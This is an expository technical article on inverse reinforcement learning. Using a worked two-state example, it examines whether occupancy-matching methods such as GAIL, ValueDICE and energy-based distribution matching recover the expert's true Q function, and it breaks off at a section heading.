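# Does occupancy matching recover the true Q function in inverse reinforcement learning?

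## What are inverse reinforcement learning, the Q function and the occupancy measure?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number for each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the algorithm is given the behaviour and has to infer the reward. Ng and Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say a solution would be useful in practice because it is unclear what reward would get a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg, though people can demonstrate both. The largest application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a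 route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

Economists have studied nearly the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Both fields assume that an agent, called the expert, behaves close to optimally for some reward that the analyst cannot see. Many machine-learning methods look for a policy, a reward or a value function under which a learner visits the same states and takes the same actions as often as the expert did, which is called occupancy matching. The value function is usually a Q function, which gives the long-run value of each action in each state. It is not obvious that a Q function that reproduces the expert's behaviour is the expert's own. The definitions needed to state this question precisely are easiest to follow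 in an example small enough to solve by hand.

### The decision process

A Markov decision process has a set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition law P(s'|s,a), the probability that the next state is s' after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The process also has a distribution ν₀ for the starting state, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor β between 0 and 1. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by β^t. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in state s.

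The analyst's data are triples (s, a, s'): where the expert was, what it did, where it ended up. No reward appears in them.

The running example has two states, L and R, and two actions. "Stay" always keeps the expert where it is, and "switch" always moves it to the other state. The expert starts in L, and the discount factor β is 1/2. The reward is ln 2 (about 0.69) for staying in L, ln 7.5 (about 2.01) for staying in R, and 0 for switching from either state. These rewards make the Q values logarithms of whole numbers.

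### From an entropy bonus to the soft Bellman equation

An expert that simply maximised discounted reward would take the same best action every time it came to a given state, ties aside. Real records do not look like that. People in the same recorded state do different things, and a model that gives such data probability zero is useless for inference. The usual remedy in machine learning is to add a bonus for randomness to the expert's objective. The bonus is the Shannon entropy of the policy in the current state,

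H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) ln π(a|s),

which is 0 when one action is certain and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of actions, when all are equally likely. The expert then follows the policy π* that maximises the expected value of

Σ_t β^t [ r(s_t, a_t) + H(π(·|s_t)) ].

The entropy weight is set to 1 here, which fixes the units of reward. Multiplying the reward and the entropy weight by the same positive number does not change the optimal policy, so the two scales cannot be identified separately from behaviour. For this reason, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, fix the weight at 1 and interpret all rewards in the resulting units. They also treat the discount factor as known, since inferring it from choices requires further assumptions or sources of information.

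Two functions describe how good things are for the expert. V*(s) is the expected discounted sum of reward and entropy bonus from state s onwards under π*. The true Q function, Q*(s,a), is the same sum for an expert that has just taken action a in state s and follows π* afterwards:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[V*(s')],

where the expectation runs over the next state s'. The entropy bonus for the present choice is part of V* and not of Q*, because in Q* the choice has already happened.

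What does the optimal policy look like? Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, reduces the question to a problem with a single state. Suppose each action a has a fixed worth x_a, and the expert picks probabilities q_a to maximise Σ_a q_a x_a − Σ_a q_a ln q_a. The entropy makes this objective strictly concave, so it has exactly one maximum. Put a multiplier η on the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1 and set the derivative with respect to q_a to zero:

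x_a − ln q_a − 1 − η = 0.

So q_a is proportional to exp(x_a), and dividing by the total gives the softmax rule, q_a = exp(x_a) / Σ_b exp(x_b). To find the objective's value at this best choice, we substitute ln q_a = x_a − ln Σ_b exp(x_b) into the objective. The x_a terms cancel, leaving ln Σ_b exp(x_b), the "log-sum-exp" of the worths. It behaves like a smoothed maximum, lying between the largest x_a and that value plus the logarithm of the number of actions.

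With many states the expert faces this same little problem in each of them, with Q*(s,a) in the place of x_a, since Q* already contains everything that happens later. Hence

π*(a|s) = exp Q*(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q*(s,b), and V*(s) = ln Σ_b exp Q*(s,b).

Putting this V* back into the definition of Q* gives the soft Bellman equation,

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[ ln Σ_b exp Q*(s',b) ].

"Soft" refers to the log-sum-exp, which replaces the maximum in the classical Bellman equation. The softmax rule can be rearranged as ln π*(a|s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s), so the log-probability of an action is its Q value minus the value of the state.

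For a given reward, the equation has one bounded solution. If the largest difference between two candidate Q functions is Δ, their log-sum-exps differ by at most Δ, so the two right-hand sides differ by at most βΔ. Two solutions would therefore satisfy Δ ≤ βΔ, which forces Δ = 0 because β < 1. The same argument shows that we can calculate the solution by starting from any guess, inserting it on the right, and repeating with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most β. In the example, starting from zero, the largest error is at most 0.004 after ten rounds.

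There is no need to iterate here, because the solution is easy to check. Take V*(L) = ln 16 and V*(R) = ln 64. Half of ln 16 is ln 4 and half of ln 64 is ln 8, so

- Q*(L, stay) = ln 2 + ln 4 = ln 8
- Q*(L, switch) = 0 + ln 8 = ln 8
- Q*(R, stay) = ln 7.5 + ln 8 = ln 60
- Q*(R, switch) = 0 + ln 4 = ln 4.

The exponentials add up to 8 + 8 = 16 in L and 60 + 4 = 64 in R, which match the two values assumed at the start. Dividing the exponential for staying by each total gives the probability that the expert stays, which is 8/16 = 1/2 in L and 60/64 = 15/16 in R. The expert is equally likely to stay or switch in L because staying has a higher immediate reward, but switching makes up the difference by leading to the better state.

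All of this assumes that the reward is given. In inverse reinforcement learning the reward is unknown. Each reward has a unique Q function, but many Q functions give the same policy, so knowing the policy is not enough to identify the Q function.

### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it produces each state-action pair:

d_π(s,a) = (1 − β) Σ_t β^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

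The factor 1 − β makes the values of d_π(s,a) sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes discounting more concretely as a random end to the trajectory. If the process stops after each step with probability 1 − β, then d_π(s,a) is the expected number of visits to the pair before the stop, multiplied by 1 − β. With β = 1/2, the expert has an even chance of continuing after each step, and the average trajectory is two steps long.

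Computing occupancies from the infinite sum is tedious, and a balance equation does it faster. Split off the term for t = 0. It contributes (1 − β)ν₀(s) to the total occupancy of state s. Every later visit to s comes from some pair (s',a') one step earlier, through the transition law and with one more factor of β. Therefore

Σ_a d_π(s,a) = (1 − β) ν₀(s) + β Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') d_π(s',a').

*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the same calculation in matrix form, for any policy. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and activity models, describes the equation as conservation of flow, in which the flow through a state equals the flow entering there from outside plus the flow arriving from other states. This description is nearly literal in transport research, where multiplying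 the expected number of visits to a road link (without the factor 1 − β) by the number of travellers gives a traffic flow.

In the example, write x for the total occupancy of L, so that R has 1 − x. The expert arrives in L by staying there, with probability 1/2, or by switching out of R, with probability 1/16:

x = 1/2 + (1/2) [ x/2 + (1 − x)/16 ].

The solution is x = 17/25 = 0.68. Dividing each state's total according to the policy gives the four occupancies.

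| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Q* | Probability under π* | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | L | ln 2 | ln 8 | 1/2 | 0.34 |
| L | switch | R | 0 | ln 8 | 1/2 | 0.34 |
| R | stay | R | ln 7.5 | ln 60 | 15/16 | 0.30 |
| R | switch | L | 0 | ln 4 | 1/16 | 0.02 |

L has twice the occupancy of R, even though R is more rewarding and the expert rarely leaves it, because the expert starts in L and later steps are heavily discounted.

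*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), which made occupancy matching central to the field, leaves out the factor 1 − β, so its occupancies in this example would be twice as large and sum to 2. The paper relies on two properties. The first is that the expected discounted total of any quantity attached to state-action pairs is the sum of that quantity weighted by the occupancies. For the reward in the example, this sum is 2 × (0.34 ln 2 + 0.30 ln 7.5) = 1.680. The entropy bonus is ln 2 in L and 0.234 in R, which adds 2 × (0.68 × 0.693 + 0.32 × 0.234) = 1.092. The total is 2.773, or ln 16, which matches the value V*(L) found earlier by a quite different method.

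The other property, which Ho and Ermon take from Syed and colleagues, is that policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one once the start distribution and the transition law are fixed. A policy determines its occupancies through the flow equation. In the other direction, the policy is the share of each action in its state's total,

π(a|s) = d_π(s,a) / Σ_b d_π(s,b),

and 0.30/0.32 is indeed 15/16. The formula needs a state with positive occupancy. If the expert never reaches a state, the ratio is 0/0 and the data contain nothing about what it would do there. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, accordingly confine their problem to states that the expert reaches with positive probability. In the example that restriction costs nothing, since the expert reaches both states and takes both actions in each.

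The reward does not appear in these formulas and affects the occupancy measure d only through the policy. In a known environment, the expert's occupancies therefore carry the same information as its action probabilities in the states it visits.

### The same equations in econometrics

Economists explain varied behaviour differently, using dynamic discrete choice models. In every period the agent sees a private shock ε_a for each action and takes the action with the largest Q*(s,a) + ε_a. The agent does not randomise, but its choices look random to the analyst, who does not see the shocks.

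If the shocks are independent Gumbel variables with unit scale and mean zero, this model gives the same two formulas as the entropy model, and the same soft Bellman equation. A Gumbel variable with location ν and unit scale has distribution function exp(−exp(−(x − ν))) and mean ν + 0.577, where 0.577 is Euler's constant. The probability that independent Gumbel variables with locations ν_a all lie below x is the product of their distribution functions, exp(−exp(−x) Σ_a exp(ν_a)). Their maximum is therefore also a Gumbel variable, with location ln Σ_a exp(ν_a). Since the shocks have mean zero, the expected value of the best action is exactly ln Σ_a exp Q*(s,a). A similar integral shows that the probability that action a is the best is given by the softmax formula.

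In Kang's statement of the equivalence, the same reward and discount give the same Q*, the same π* and the same distribution of observed trajectories in both models. The mean-zero condition affects only the level of the Q values. Standard Gumbel shocks, whose mean is 0.577, would raise every Q value in the two-state example by 0.577 without changing the policy. The more important conditions are that the shocks must enter the reward additively and be independent across actions and periods, and that the next observed state may depend on the present state and action but not on the shocks. *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) derives the soft Bellman equation from hidden Gumbel noise under similar conditions. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that economists adopted both the Gumbel shape and the independence largely because they make the computation manageable.

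The two accounts also give the entropy term different meanings. For an economist, it is the average shock attached to the action the agent chooses. An expert that switches out of R chooses an action with a Q value of ln 4 over one with ln 60, so its shock for switching must have been unusually favourable. On average, that shock is −ln(1/16), about 2.77. When the expert stays, the average shock for staying is only 0.06. Weighting these averages by the probabilities of switching and staying, 1/16 and 15/16, gives 0.234, the entropy in R. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own decision rules, and shocks do seem the more natural explanation for human subjects. Both accounts predict the same states and actions, so records of these can't show which account is right.

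Kang and colleagues call the equivalence a folk theorem and credit Ermon and colleagues with first observing it in *Learning Large-Scale Dynamic Discrete Choice Models of Spatio-Temporal Preferences* (2015), which treats inferring the preferences of migratory herders in East Africa as an inverse reinforcement learning problem. Mai and Jaillet's *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks* (2020) extended the equivalence from finite to infinite horizons and argued that it holds for the inverse problem as well as the forward one. Econometric theorems about what can be inferred from choices, several of which predate inverse reinforcement learning, therefore apply directly to Q*.

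### What it means to recover something

An analyst may want to recover the expert's policy, reward or Q function from its recorded behaviour. The policy is enough for imitation. To make a car drive as the expert does on the same roads, the analyst needs only the expert's action probabilities, which can be estimated by ordinary supervised learning. The reward matters when the analyst wants to predict behaviour after conditions change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past behaviour alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute behaviour under other taxes.

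Q* is closely tied to the reward. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives

r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − β E[ ln Σ_b exp Q*(s',b) ],

so anyone who knows Q*, the discount and the transition law can compute r exactly. For staying in R this is ln 60 − ln 8 = ln 7.5. Solving the equation forwards leads from r back to Q*, and the softmax leads from Q* to the policy. Going from the policy to Q* is the difficult direction. A Q function can therefore be perfectly good for imitation and still give a false reward when somebody puts it into this formula.

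Claims that a method "recovers" the Q function also conflate three properties, though a method can have one without the others. One is identification, which concerns what could be learned from unlimited data. Rawat and Rust frame it as the question of whether a policy determines the reward, discount and transition law that together produce it. If two different Q functions fit the full distribution of the data and satisfy every assumption made, Q is not identified, and a larger sample will not show which one is correct.

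An estimator is consistent if its output approaches the true quantity as the sample grows without limit. This is possible only if the quantity is identified, and even then an estimator can be inconsistent because it uses the data badly. In the example, the observed share of "stay" among the expert's choices in R is a consistent estimator of 15/16. Whether Q*(R, stay) has a consistent estimator depends on what else the analyst knows, such as the reward of one action in each state.

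An algorithm converges when it reaches the optimum of its objective on the data it has, whether or not that optimum is the true Q function. Kang and colleagues report optimisation error and statistical error separately for their method. The optimisation error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4) over T gradient steps, and the statistical error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2) over N observations. A proof of the optimisation rate alone would not rule out fast and reliable convergence to the wrong Q function.

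A quantity computed from the reward can be identifiable even when the reward itself is not. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the difference in value between two policies, in the same environment and at the same discount, is the same for every reward that explains the expert's behaviour. They can estimate that difference, with valid confidence intervals, without knowing which of those rewards is the expert's.

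## What do occupancy-matching methods optimise, and what do they return?

Researchers often inferred a reward only so they could run reinforcement learning on it, and then judged the result by the final policy's performance. Ho and Ermon asked which policy this two-step procedure produces and whether an algorithm could find it directly. They did not aim to recover the expert's reward or Q function.

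### Inverse and then forward reinforcement learning

For a reward r and a policy π, write R_r(π) for the expected discounted sum of rewards and H(π) for the expected discounted sum of entropy bonuses. The inverse step chooses the reward that minimises

ψ(r) + max_π [ R_r(π) + H(π) ] − R_r(π*),

where ψ is a convex penalty on the reward. (Ho and Ermon write the problem in costs, which are negative rewards.) Leave the penalty out for a moment. The maximum is what the best learner could earn under r, entropy bonus included, and the last term is what the expert earns without its bonus. A learner can always copy the expert, so the difference never falls below H(π*), and it equals H(π*) exactly when the expert's policy is the best one for r. In the two-state example, a reward of zero everywhere gives a difference of 2 ln 2, or 1.386, because the best learner then simply randomises evenly for ever.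 The true reward brings the difference down to 1.092, the expert's own entropy total, though other rewards do so too.

The forward step runs entropy-regularised reinforcement learning on the reward just found. To see what comes out, fix the policy first and let the reward respond to it. The reward matters only through the penalty and through the gap between the expert's and the learner's earnings, which is

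Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) [ρ*(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)],

where ρ is the occupancy without the factor 1 − β. The largest value that this sum minus ψ(r) can take, over all rewards, is by definition the convex conjugate of ψ at ρ* − ρ_π. Call it Ψ. The two steps together therefore return the policy that minimises

Ψ(ρ* − ρ_π) − H(π).

We can swap the order of the two optimisations because the possible occupancy measures form a compact convex set and the entropy is strictly concave in them. Ψ acts as a distance between the learner's occupancies and the expert's, and the choice of ψ determines which distance.

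With no penalty, Ψ is infinite unless the two measures are equal, because an arbitrarily large reward can magnify any discrepancy. The learner must therefore match the expert exactly. The reward is then a set of Lagrange multipliers, one for each state-action pair, that enforce the match, and more than one set can do so. Ho and Ermon conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is the dual of an occupancy-matching problem.

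Occupancies determine the policy in every visited state, so a learner that exactly matches the expert's occupancies follows π* wherever the expert goes. The occupancies also determine the differences between Q values within a state, but not the Q values themselves. For example, the ratio 0.30/0.02 gives ln 15, which is the difference between the Q values ln 60 and ln 4.

Exact matching works badly on real data because a finite sample from a large environment leaves most state-action pairs unseen, and the learner would have to avoid every one of them. Older apprenticeship learning methods instead use a penalty that rules out every reward outside a restricted class, such as linear combinations of a few features. These methods scale well, but they can fail to recover the expert's policy if no reward in the class explains it. Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that allowed nearly any reward and still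 gave a smooth distance.

### GAIL and its discriminator

Their choice led to generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. The distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence JS(p, q) is zero when the distributions p and q are equal and positive otherwise. GAIL minimises JS(d_π, d*) − λH(π) over policies π, where d_π and d* are the occupancy measures of π and the expert, and λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the entropy H(π).

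Nobody can evaluate this divergence directly in a large environment, so GAIL trains a classifier to do it. The classifier, or discriminator, sees state-action pairs from both sources and outputs D(s,a), its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert. Training pushes it to maximise

Σ_{s,a} [ d*(s,a) ln D(s,a) + d_π(s,a) ln(1 − D(s,a)) ].

Each pair can be treated separately. Setting the derivative d*/D − d_π/(1 − D) to zero gives the optimal discriminator,

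D(s,a) = d*(s,a) / [d*(s,a) + d_π(s,a)],

and substituting this back gives −ln 4 + 2 JS(d_π, d*). A learner that makes the discriminator's best score as low as possible is therefore minimising the divergence. The algorithm alternates between the two sides. It samples trajectories from the current policy, takes a gradient step on the discriminator, and then takes a reinforcement-learning step on the policy with −ln(1 − D) as the reward. (Ho and Ermon label the two sources the other way round, so that their cost is ln D.)

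From the formula for D, its log-odds are

ln [ D / (1 − D) ] = ln [ d*(s,a) / d_π(s,a) ].

This is a log ratio of occupancies, and the expert's reward does not appear in it. Suppose the learner in the example starts by choosing each action with probability 1/2. Its occupancies are 0.375 for each action in L and 0.125 for each action in R, and the divergence from the expert is 0.041. The log-odds are 0.88 for staying in R and −1.83 for switching out of it, which pushes the learner towards the expert. In L, the learner already chooses as the expert does, so the log-odds are the same for both actions, −0.10, even though their true rewards differ by 0.69.

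Once the learner matches the expert, D is 1/2 everywhere, the log-odds are zero, and the reward passed to the learner is ln 2 for every pair. Kang therefore describes GAIL as an imitation algorithm from which no one can extract a reward without further assumptions. This problem was known before 2026. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) warned that GAIL's rewards might not correspond to a true reward, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) declined to class GAIL fully as inverse reinforcement learning for the same reason, and *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) noted the discriminator's constant output of 0.5.

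When λ is positive, the entropy term keeps the learner from matching the expert exactly, so −ln(1 − D) varies a little between state-action pairs. The learner's own policy is optimal for this reward at entropy weight λ, but that policy differs slightly from the expert's, and the variation in the reward disappears as λ goes to zero. Ho and Ermon used no entropy term on eight of their nine tasks.

The GAIL experiments tested imitation, and the method did well. On a simulated humanoid, the hardest task, it matched the expert's performance with every dataset size tried, while behavioural cloning (supervised learning of actions from states) never got above 60 per cent of that level. The policies were scored with each task's true cost function, which doesn't show whether the discriminator had learned that function. An experiment that Rawat and Rust recount comes closer to testing this. Researchers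 trained a four-legged simulated "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. The GAIL-trained ant failed completely because its policy was for a body with four working legs. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which builds a separate reward term into the discriminator, supplied a reward from which the ant could learn a new crawling gait.

A discriminator can still help to estimate preferences if the reward comes from somewhere else. Rawat and Rust cite econometric work from 2023 in which the analyst simulates data from a model and trains a logistic discriminator to distinguish the simulated data from real data. In large samples, this amounts to an optimally weighted version of the method of simulated moments, which is standard in econometrics. The discriminator determines which features of the data to match, and the analyst estimates the parameters of the model.

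### ValueDICE and its value-like function

GAIL needs new trajectories from the learner after every policy update, which rules it out for an analyst who has only a record. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, removed that need with an algorithm called ValueDICE. It minimises KL(d_π‖d*), and it starts from a classical formula by Donsker and Varadhan:

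−KL(d_π‖d*) = min_x { ln Σ d*(s,a) exp x(s,a) − Σ d_π(s,a) x(s,a) }.

Setting the derivative with respect to x(s,a) to zero shows that the best x is ln(d_π/d*) + C, where C can be any constant. The trouble is the second sum, which still requires samples from the learner. Kostrikov and colleagues get rid of it by writing x as a difference,

x(s,a) = f(s,a) − β E[f(s',a')],

where s' is the next state and a' is the learner's action there. (They call the function ν.) Averaged over the learner's occupancies, these differences telescope. The discounted f at each step cancels against the one subtracted at the step before, and only the first step survives, so the second sum equals (1 − β) E[f(s₀,a₀)]. The full problem is

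max_π min_f { ln E_{d*}[ exp( f(s,a) − β E[f(s',a')] ) ] − (1 − β) E[f(s₀,a₀)] }.

Everything in it can be estimated from the expert's transitions, a sample of starting states, and the learner's action probabilities.

The function f looks very much like a Q function. Combining the best x with the change of variables gives

f(s,a) = ln [ d_π(s,a) / d*(s,a) ] + C + β E[f(s',a')],

a Bellman equation in which the log ratio takes the place of the reward. Kostrikov and colleagues themselves call the function "a sort of Q-value function", and *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) likewise describes ValueDICE as learning the Q function of an adversarial reward. The learner chooses actions that make f small, so −f is the natural thing to compare with Q*.

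At a perfect match the log ratio is zero, and the equation becomes f(s,a) = C + β E[f(s',a')] for every pair. Its only bounded solution is the constant C/(1 − β), for the same reason that the soft Bellman equation has only one. The objective at this solution is C − (1 − β) × C/(1 − β) = 0, as it should be for two identical distributions. Kostrikov and colleagues take C to be zero, so f is zero everywhere.

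The table sets this function and GAIL's log-odds beside the true quantities in the example, with C = 0.

| State | Action | True reward | Q* | Log-odds, uniform learner | −f, uniform learner | Log-odds and −f, matched learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | 0.69 | 2.08 | −0.10 | −0.29 | 0 |
| L | switch | 0 | 2.08 | −0.10 | −0.48 | 0 |
| R | stay | 2.01 | 4.09 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0 |
| R | switch | 0 | 1.39 | −1.83 | −2.03 | 0 |

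−f disagrees with Q* even before the occupancies match. The expert is indifferent between its two actions in L, but −f is 0.19 higher for staying, because switching leads to R, where the uniform learner's choices differ from the expert's. Once the occupancies match, −f no longer ranks the actions. Applying the softmax to −f as if it were Q* would then predict that the expert leaves R half the time, but it actually leaves one time in sixteen. ValueDICE avoids this error only because it stores the policy separately.

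The word "value" is misleading here, because a value function belongs to a particular reward and policy. Q* is the value of the expert's reward, plus an entropy bonus, when later actions follow the expert's policy. In ValueDICE, the reward measures how far the learner still is from the expert, later actions follow the learner's policy, and there is no entropy bonus. GAIL's policy step uses a similar function, which Ho and Ermon write as Q. It is the expected discounted sum of their cost, and at a perfect match with β = 1/2 it equals −2 ln 2 for every state and action. Both functions are correct values, but of a reward other than the expert's, and more data or better training would only bring them closer to a constant.

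The policy is a more defensible output, at least in states the data cover. In one experiment, Kostrikov and colleagues arranged states in a ring and supplied expert data for only three of them, which they acknowledged made recovering the true expert an ill-defined problem. ValueDICE learned a policy that headed back towards those three states from all the others. This is sensible behaviour, but it doesn't show what the expert would have done in the other states.

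Kostrikov and colleagues found that ValueDICE beat behavioural cloning from a single trajectory, even when both used the same regularisation. But *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) showed that ValueDICE can reduce to behavioural cloning when it runs only on a record, and that cloning with weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, nearly matches the expert too. The paper also found that ValueDICE stops working if the expert's trajectory is subsampled, so that the record contains only some of its steps.

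*SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) raises two separate objections. The objective contains the logarithm of an expectation, so gradients computed from small batches are biased, and mixing in the learner's past experience changes the matching problem. The mixture does change the divergence, but Kostrikov and colleagues show that the expert's policy remains the optimum, so the second objection is less serious than it sounds. SoftDICE itself adds an entropy term and recovered the expert's policy from one trajectory in the paper's tests, but none of these repairs was meant to recover Q*.

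### Energy-based distribution matching

Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020), in *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, took a different route to learning from a record alone. They had applications such as healthcare in mind, where trying out a half-trained policy is not an option. Minimising KL(d*‖d_π) means maximising

E_{d*}[ ln π(a|s) ] + E_{d*}[ ln d_π(s) ],

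where d_π(s) is the learner's total occupancy of state s. The first term is behavioural cloning. The second cannot be computed without running the policy, and Jarrett and colleagues put a model in its place.

The model of state occupancy needs no parameters beyond the policy's. A softmax policy has a logit g(s,a) for each action, and adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the policy unchanged. The model uses this freedom to represent how often each state occurs, by setting the modelled frequency of s proportional to Σ_a exp g(s,a). It is called energy-based because in physics the negative logarithm of such a sum is an energy.

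The scores of a softmax policy need not be Q*, even though Q* also produces π* through a softmax. In the example, energy-based matching with a free score for every state-action pair can fit the expert's occupancies perfectly. The sums of exponentials in L and R are then in the ratio 0.68 to 0.32, or 17 to 8, whereas for Q* they are 16 and 64. The method gets the policy right but ranks the two states in the wrong order, because the level of its scores in each state reflects how much time the expert spends there, and the expert spends more time in L.

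With fewer parameters, the policy can also be wrong. *A Critique of Strictly Batch Imitation Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) points out that the modelled state distribution does not use the environment's transition probabilities, so it may be unrelated to the states the policy would visit. In one of the paper's examples, the expert starts in a fixed state and can never leave it, yet the model can assign equal frequency to every state.

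Their more damaging example has two states and a single parameter θ. The probability of the second action is e^θ/(1 + e^θ) in the first state and e^{θ/2}/(1 + e^{θ/2}) in the second, and the expert has θ = 1. The policy class contains the expert exactly, and behavioural cloning would find it with enough data. But at θ = 1, where the cloning gradient is zero, the gradient of the modelled log-frequency is −0.245 for the second state. Swamy and colleagues don't give the gradient for the first state, but the same calculation yields +0.175, so the two cancel only if the expert spends 58.4 per cent of its time in the first state. Under any other dynamics, the objective moves a learner away from the expert's policy after the learner has found it, even with unlimited data.

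Jarrett and colleagues acknowledged that the policy and the state model were no longer linked through the dynamics, and called that "the price we pay". They also claimed that the extra term added no bias, which the counterexample contradicts. Swamy and colleagues report that Jarrett and colleagues later published a blog post acknowledging the problem with their notation. In the original experiments, the method outperformed other offline methods, with the largest gains when demonstrations were few. Those results are compatible with the critique, because a term that biases the estimate in large samples can still reduce its variance in small ones.

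### Variants in use in 2025 and 2026

The objectives from 2016 and 2019 are still current. Kang's lecture note of June 2026 lists occupancy matching among the four dominant families on the machine-learning side of the field, alongside AIRL, offline maximum-likelihood methods, and IQ-Learn, which fits a Q function directly. In the note, GAIL's policy step uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is newer than the algorithm Ho and Ermon used, and ValueDICE represents the offline case. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the Jensen-Shannon objective with its entropy term in a study of imitation among several interacting agents. Changing the policy optimiser makes training easier or faster, but the log-odds at a perfect match are still zero. In transport research, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* similarly warns that matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences.

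Kang also mentions variants in which the discriminator sees only states. These are useful when actions aren't recorded, as in a video of someone working, but matching states is a weaker requirement than matching state-action pairs and may recover less about the expert. In the example, a learner that stays with probability 0.4 in L and 0.725 in R has exactly the expert's state occupancies, 0.68 and 0.32, although the expert stays with probability 0.5 in L and 0.9375 in R.

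## Does a matched occupancy make the Bellman equation hold?

A learner that matches the expert's occupancies follows the expert's policy in every state the expert visits. Suppose the softmax of some Q function is that policy. If this Q function satisfied the soft Bellman equation for the expert's reward at every state-action pair, it would be Q*, because the equation has only one bounded solution. Kang and colleagues argue, in an appendix to the June 2026 version of their paper, that matching occupancies does not guarantee that the equation holds. Their conclusion is correct, but the lemma behind it does not quite prove it. Kang's lecture note from the same month gives a better version of the argument.

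Both versions use the Bellman residual, which is the left side of a Bellman equation minus its right side at one state-action pair. The equation holds everywhere when every residual is zero.

### The telescoping identity

The argument is simplest without the entropy bonus. Write Q_π(s,a) for the expected discounted reward alone, from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Even for the expert's policy this is not the same as Q*. In the two-state example, staying in R has a reward-only value of 3.84, whereas Q*(R, stay) is ln 60, or 4.09. The function Q_π satisfies its own Bellman equation, Q_π = T_π Q_π, where T_π turns any function f of states and actions into

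(T_π f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[f(s',a')],

with a' drawn from π in the next state s'.

Now average the residual f − T_π f over the occupancies of π. Writing the occupancies out as a sum over time gives

(1 − β) Σ_t β^t E[ f(s_t,a_t) − r(s_t,a_t) − β f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) ].

As in ValueDICE, the f terms telescope and leave only f(s₀,a₀), while the rewards add up to Q_π(s₀,a₀). Therefore

Σ_{s,a} d_π(s,a) [f − T_π f](s,a) = (1 − β) E[ f(s₀,a₀) − Q_π(s₀,a₀) ].

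The right side depends only on the start of the trajectory, so the average residual is zero as long as f has the correct expected value at the start, however wrong f is later.

The identity still holds when we add the entropy bonus back. For any Q whose softmax is π*, the average soft residual over the expert's occupancies is (1 − β) E[V_Q(s₀) − V*(s₀)], where V_Q(s) = ln Σ_b exp Q(s,b).

Kang states the reward-only identity for an arbitrary candidate Q and stresses that its left side is a "single weighted average" of residuals. Positive residuals in one part of the environment can offset negative ones in another. Matching occupancies can at most equate averages of this kind, but the Bellman equation must hold separately at every state-action pair.

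### An error that the average misses

In the example, adding a number k to both Q* values in R and leaving L unchanged does not change the softmax in R. The policy and its occupancies therefore still match the expert's exactly, but V_Q(R) rises by k.

Staying in L leads back to L, so neither side of that equation changes. Switching out of L leads to R, so only the right side rises, by k/2. For staying in R, the left side rises by k and the right side by k/2. For switching out of R, only the left side rises.

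| State | Action | Occupancy | Residual for the true reward | Occupancy × residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| L | switch | 0.34 | −k/2 | −0.17k |
| R | stay | 0.30 | k/2 | 0.15k |
| R | switch | 0.02 | k | 0.02k |

The last column sums to zero for every k, so the average is zero even though three of the four equations fail by as much as we like.

The cancellation is the flow equation for R in another form. R has an occupancy of 0.32, so raising its Q values by k adds 0.32k to the occupancy-weighted sum of the left sides. It also adds k/2 to the right side for each of the two pairs that lead into R. Those pairs have a combined occupancy of 0.64, so the weighted sum of the right sides also rises by 0.32k. The amounts are equal because the expert never starts in R.

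The result is different if we add k to the Q values in L instead. The residuals are k/2 for staying in L, k for switching out of L, 0 for staying in R and −k/2 for switching out of R. Their average is k/2, although the policy and the occupancies again match perfectly. So for a separately fitted Q function, a match does not guarantee that even the average residual is zero. That requires more information, such as the expert's total reward from the start, which would fix V_Q(L).

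### One starting point or every starting point

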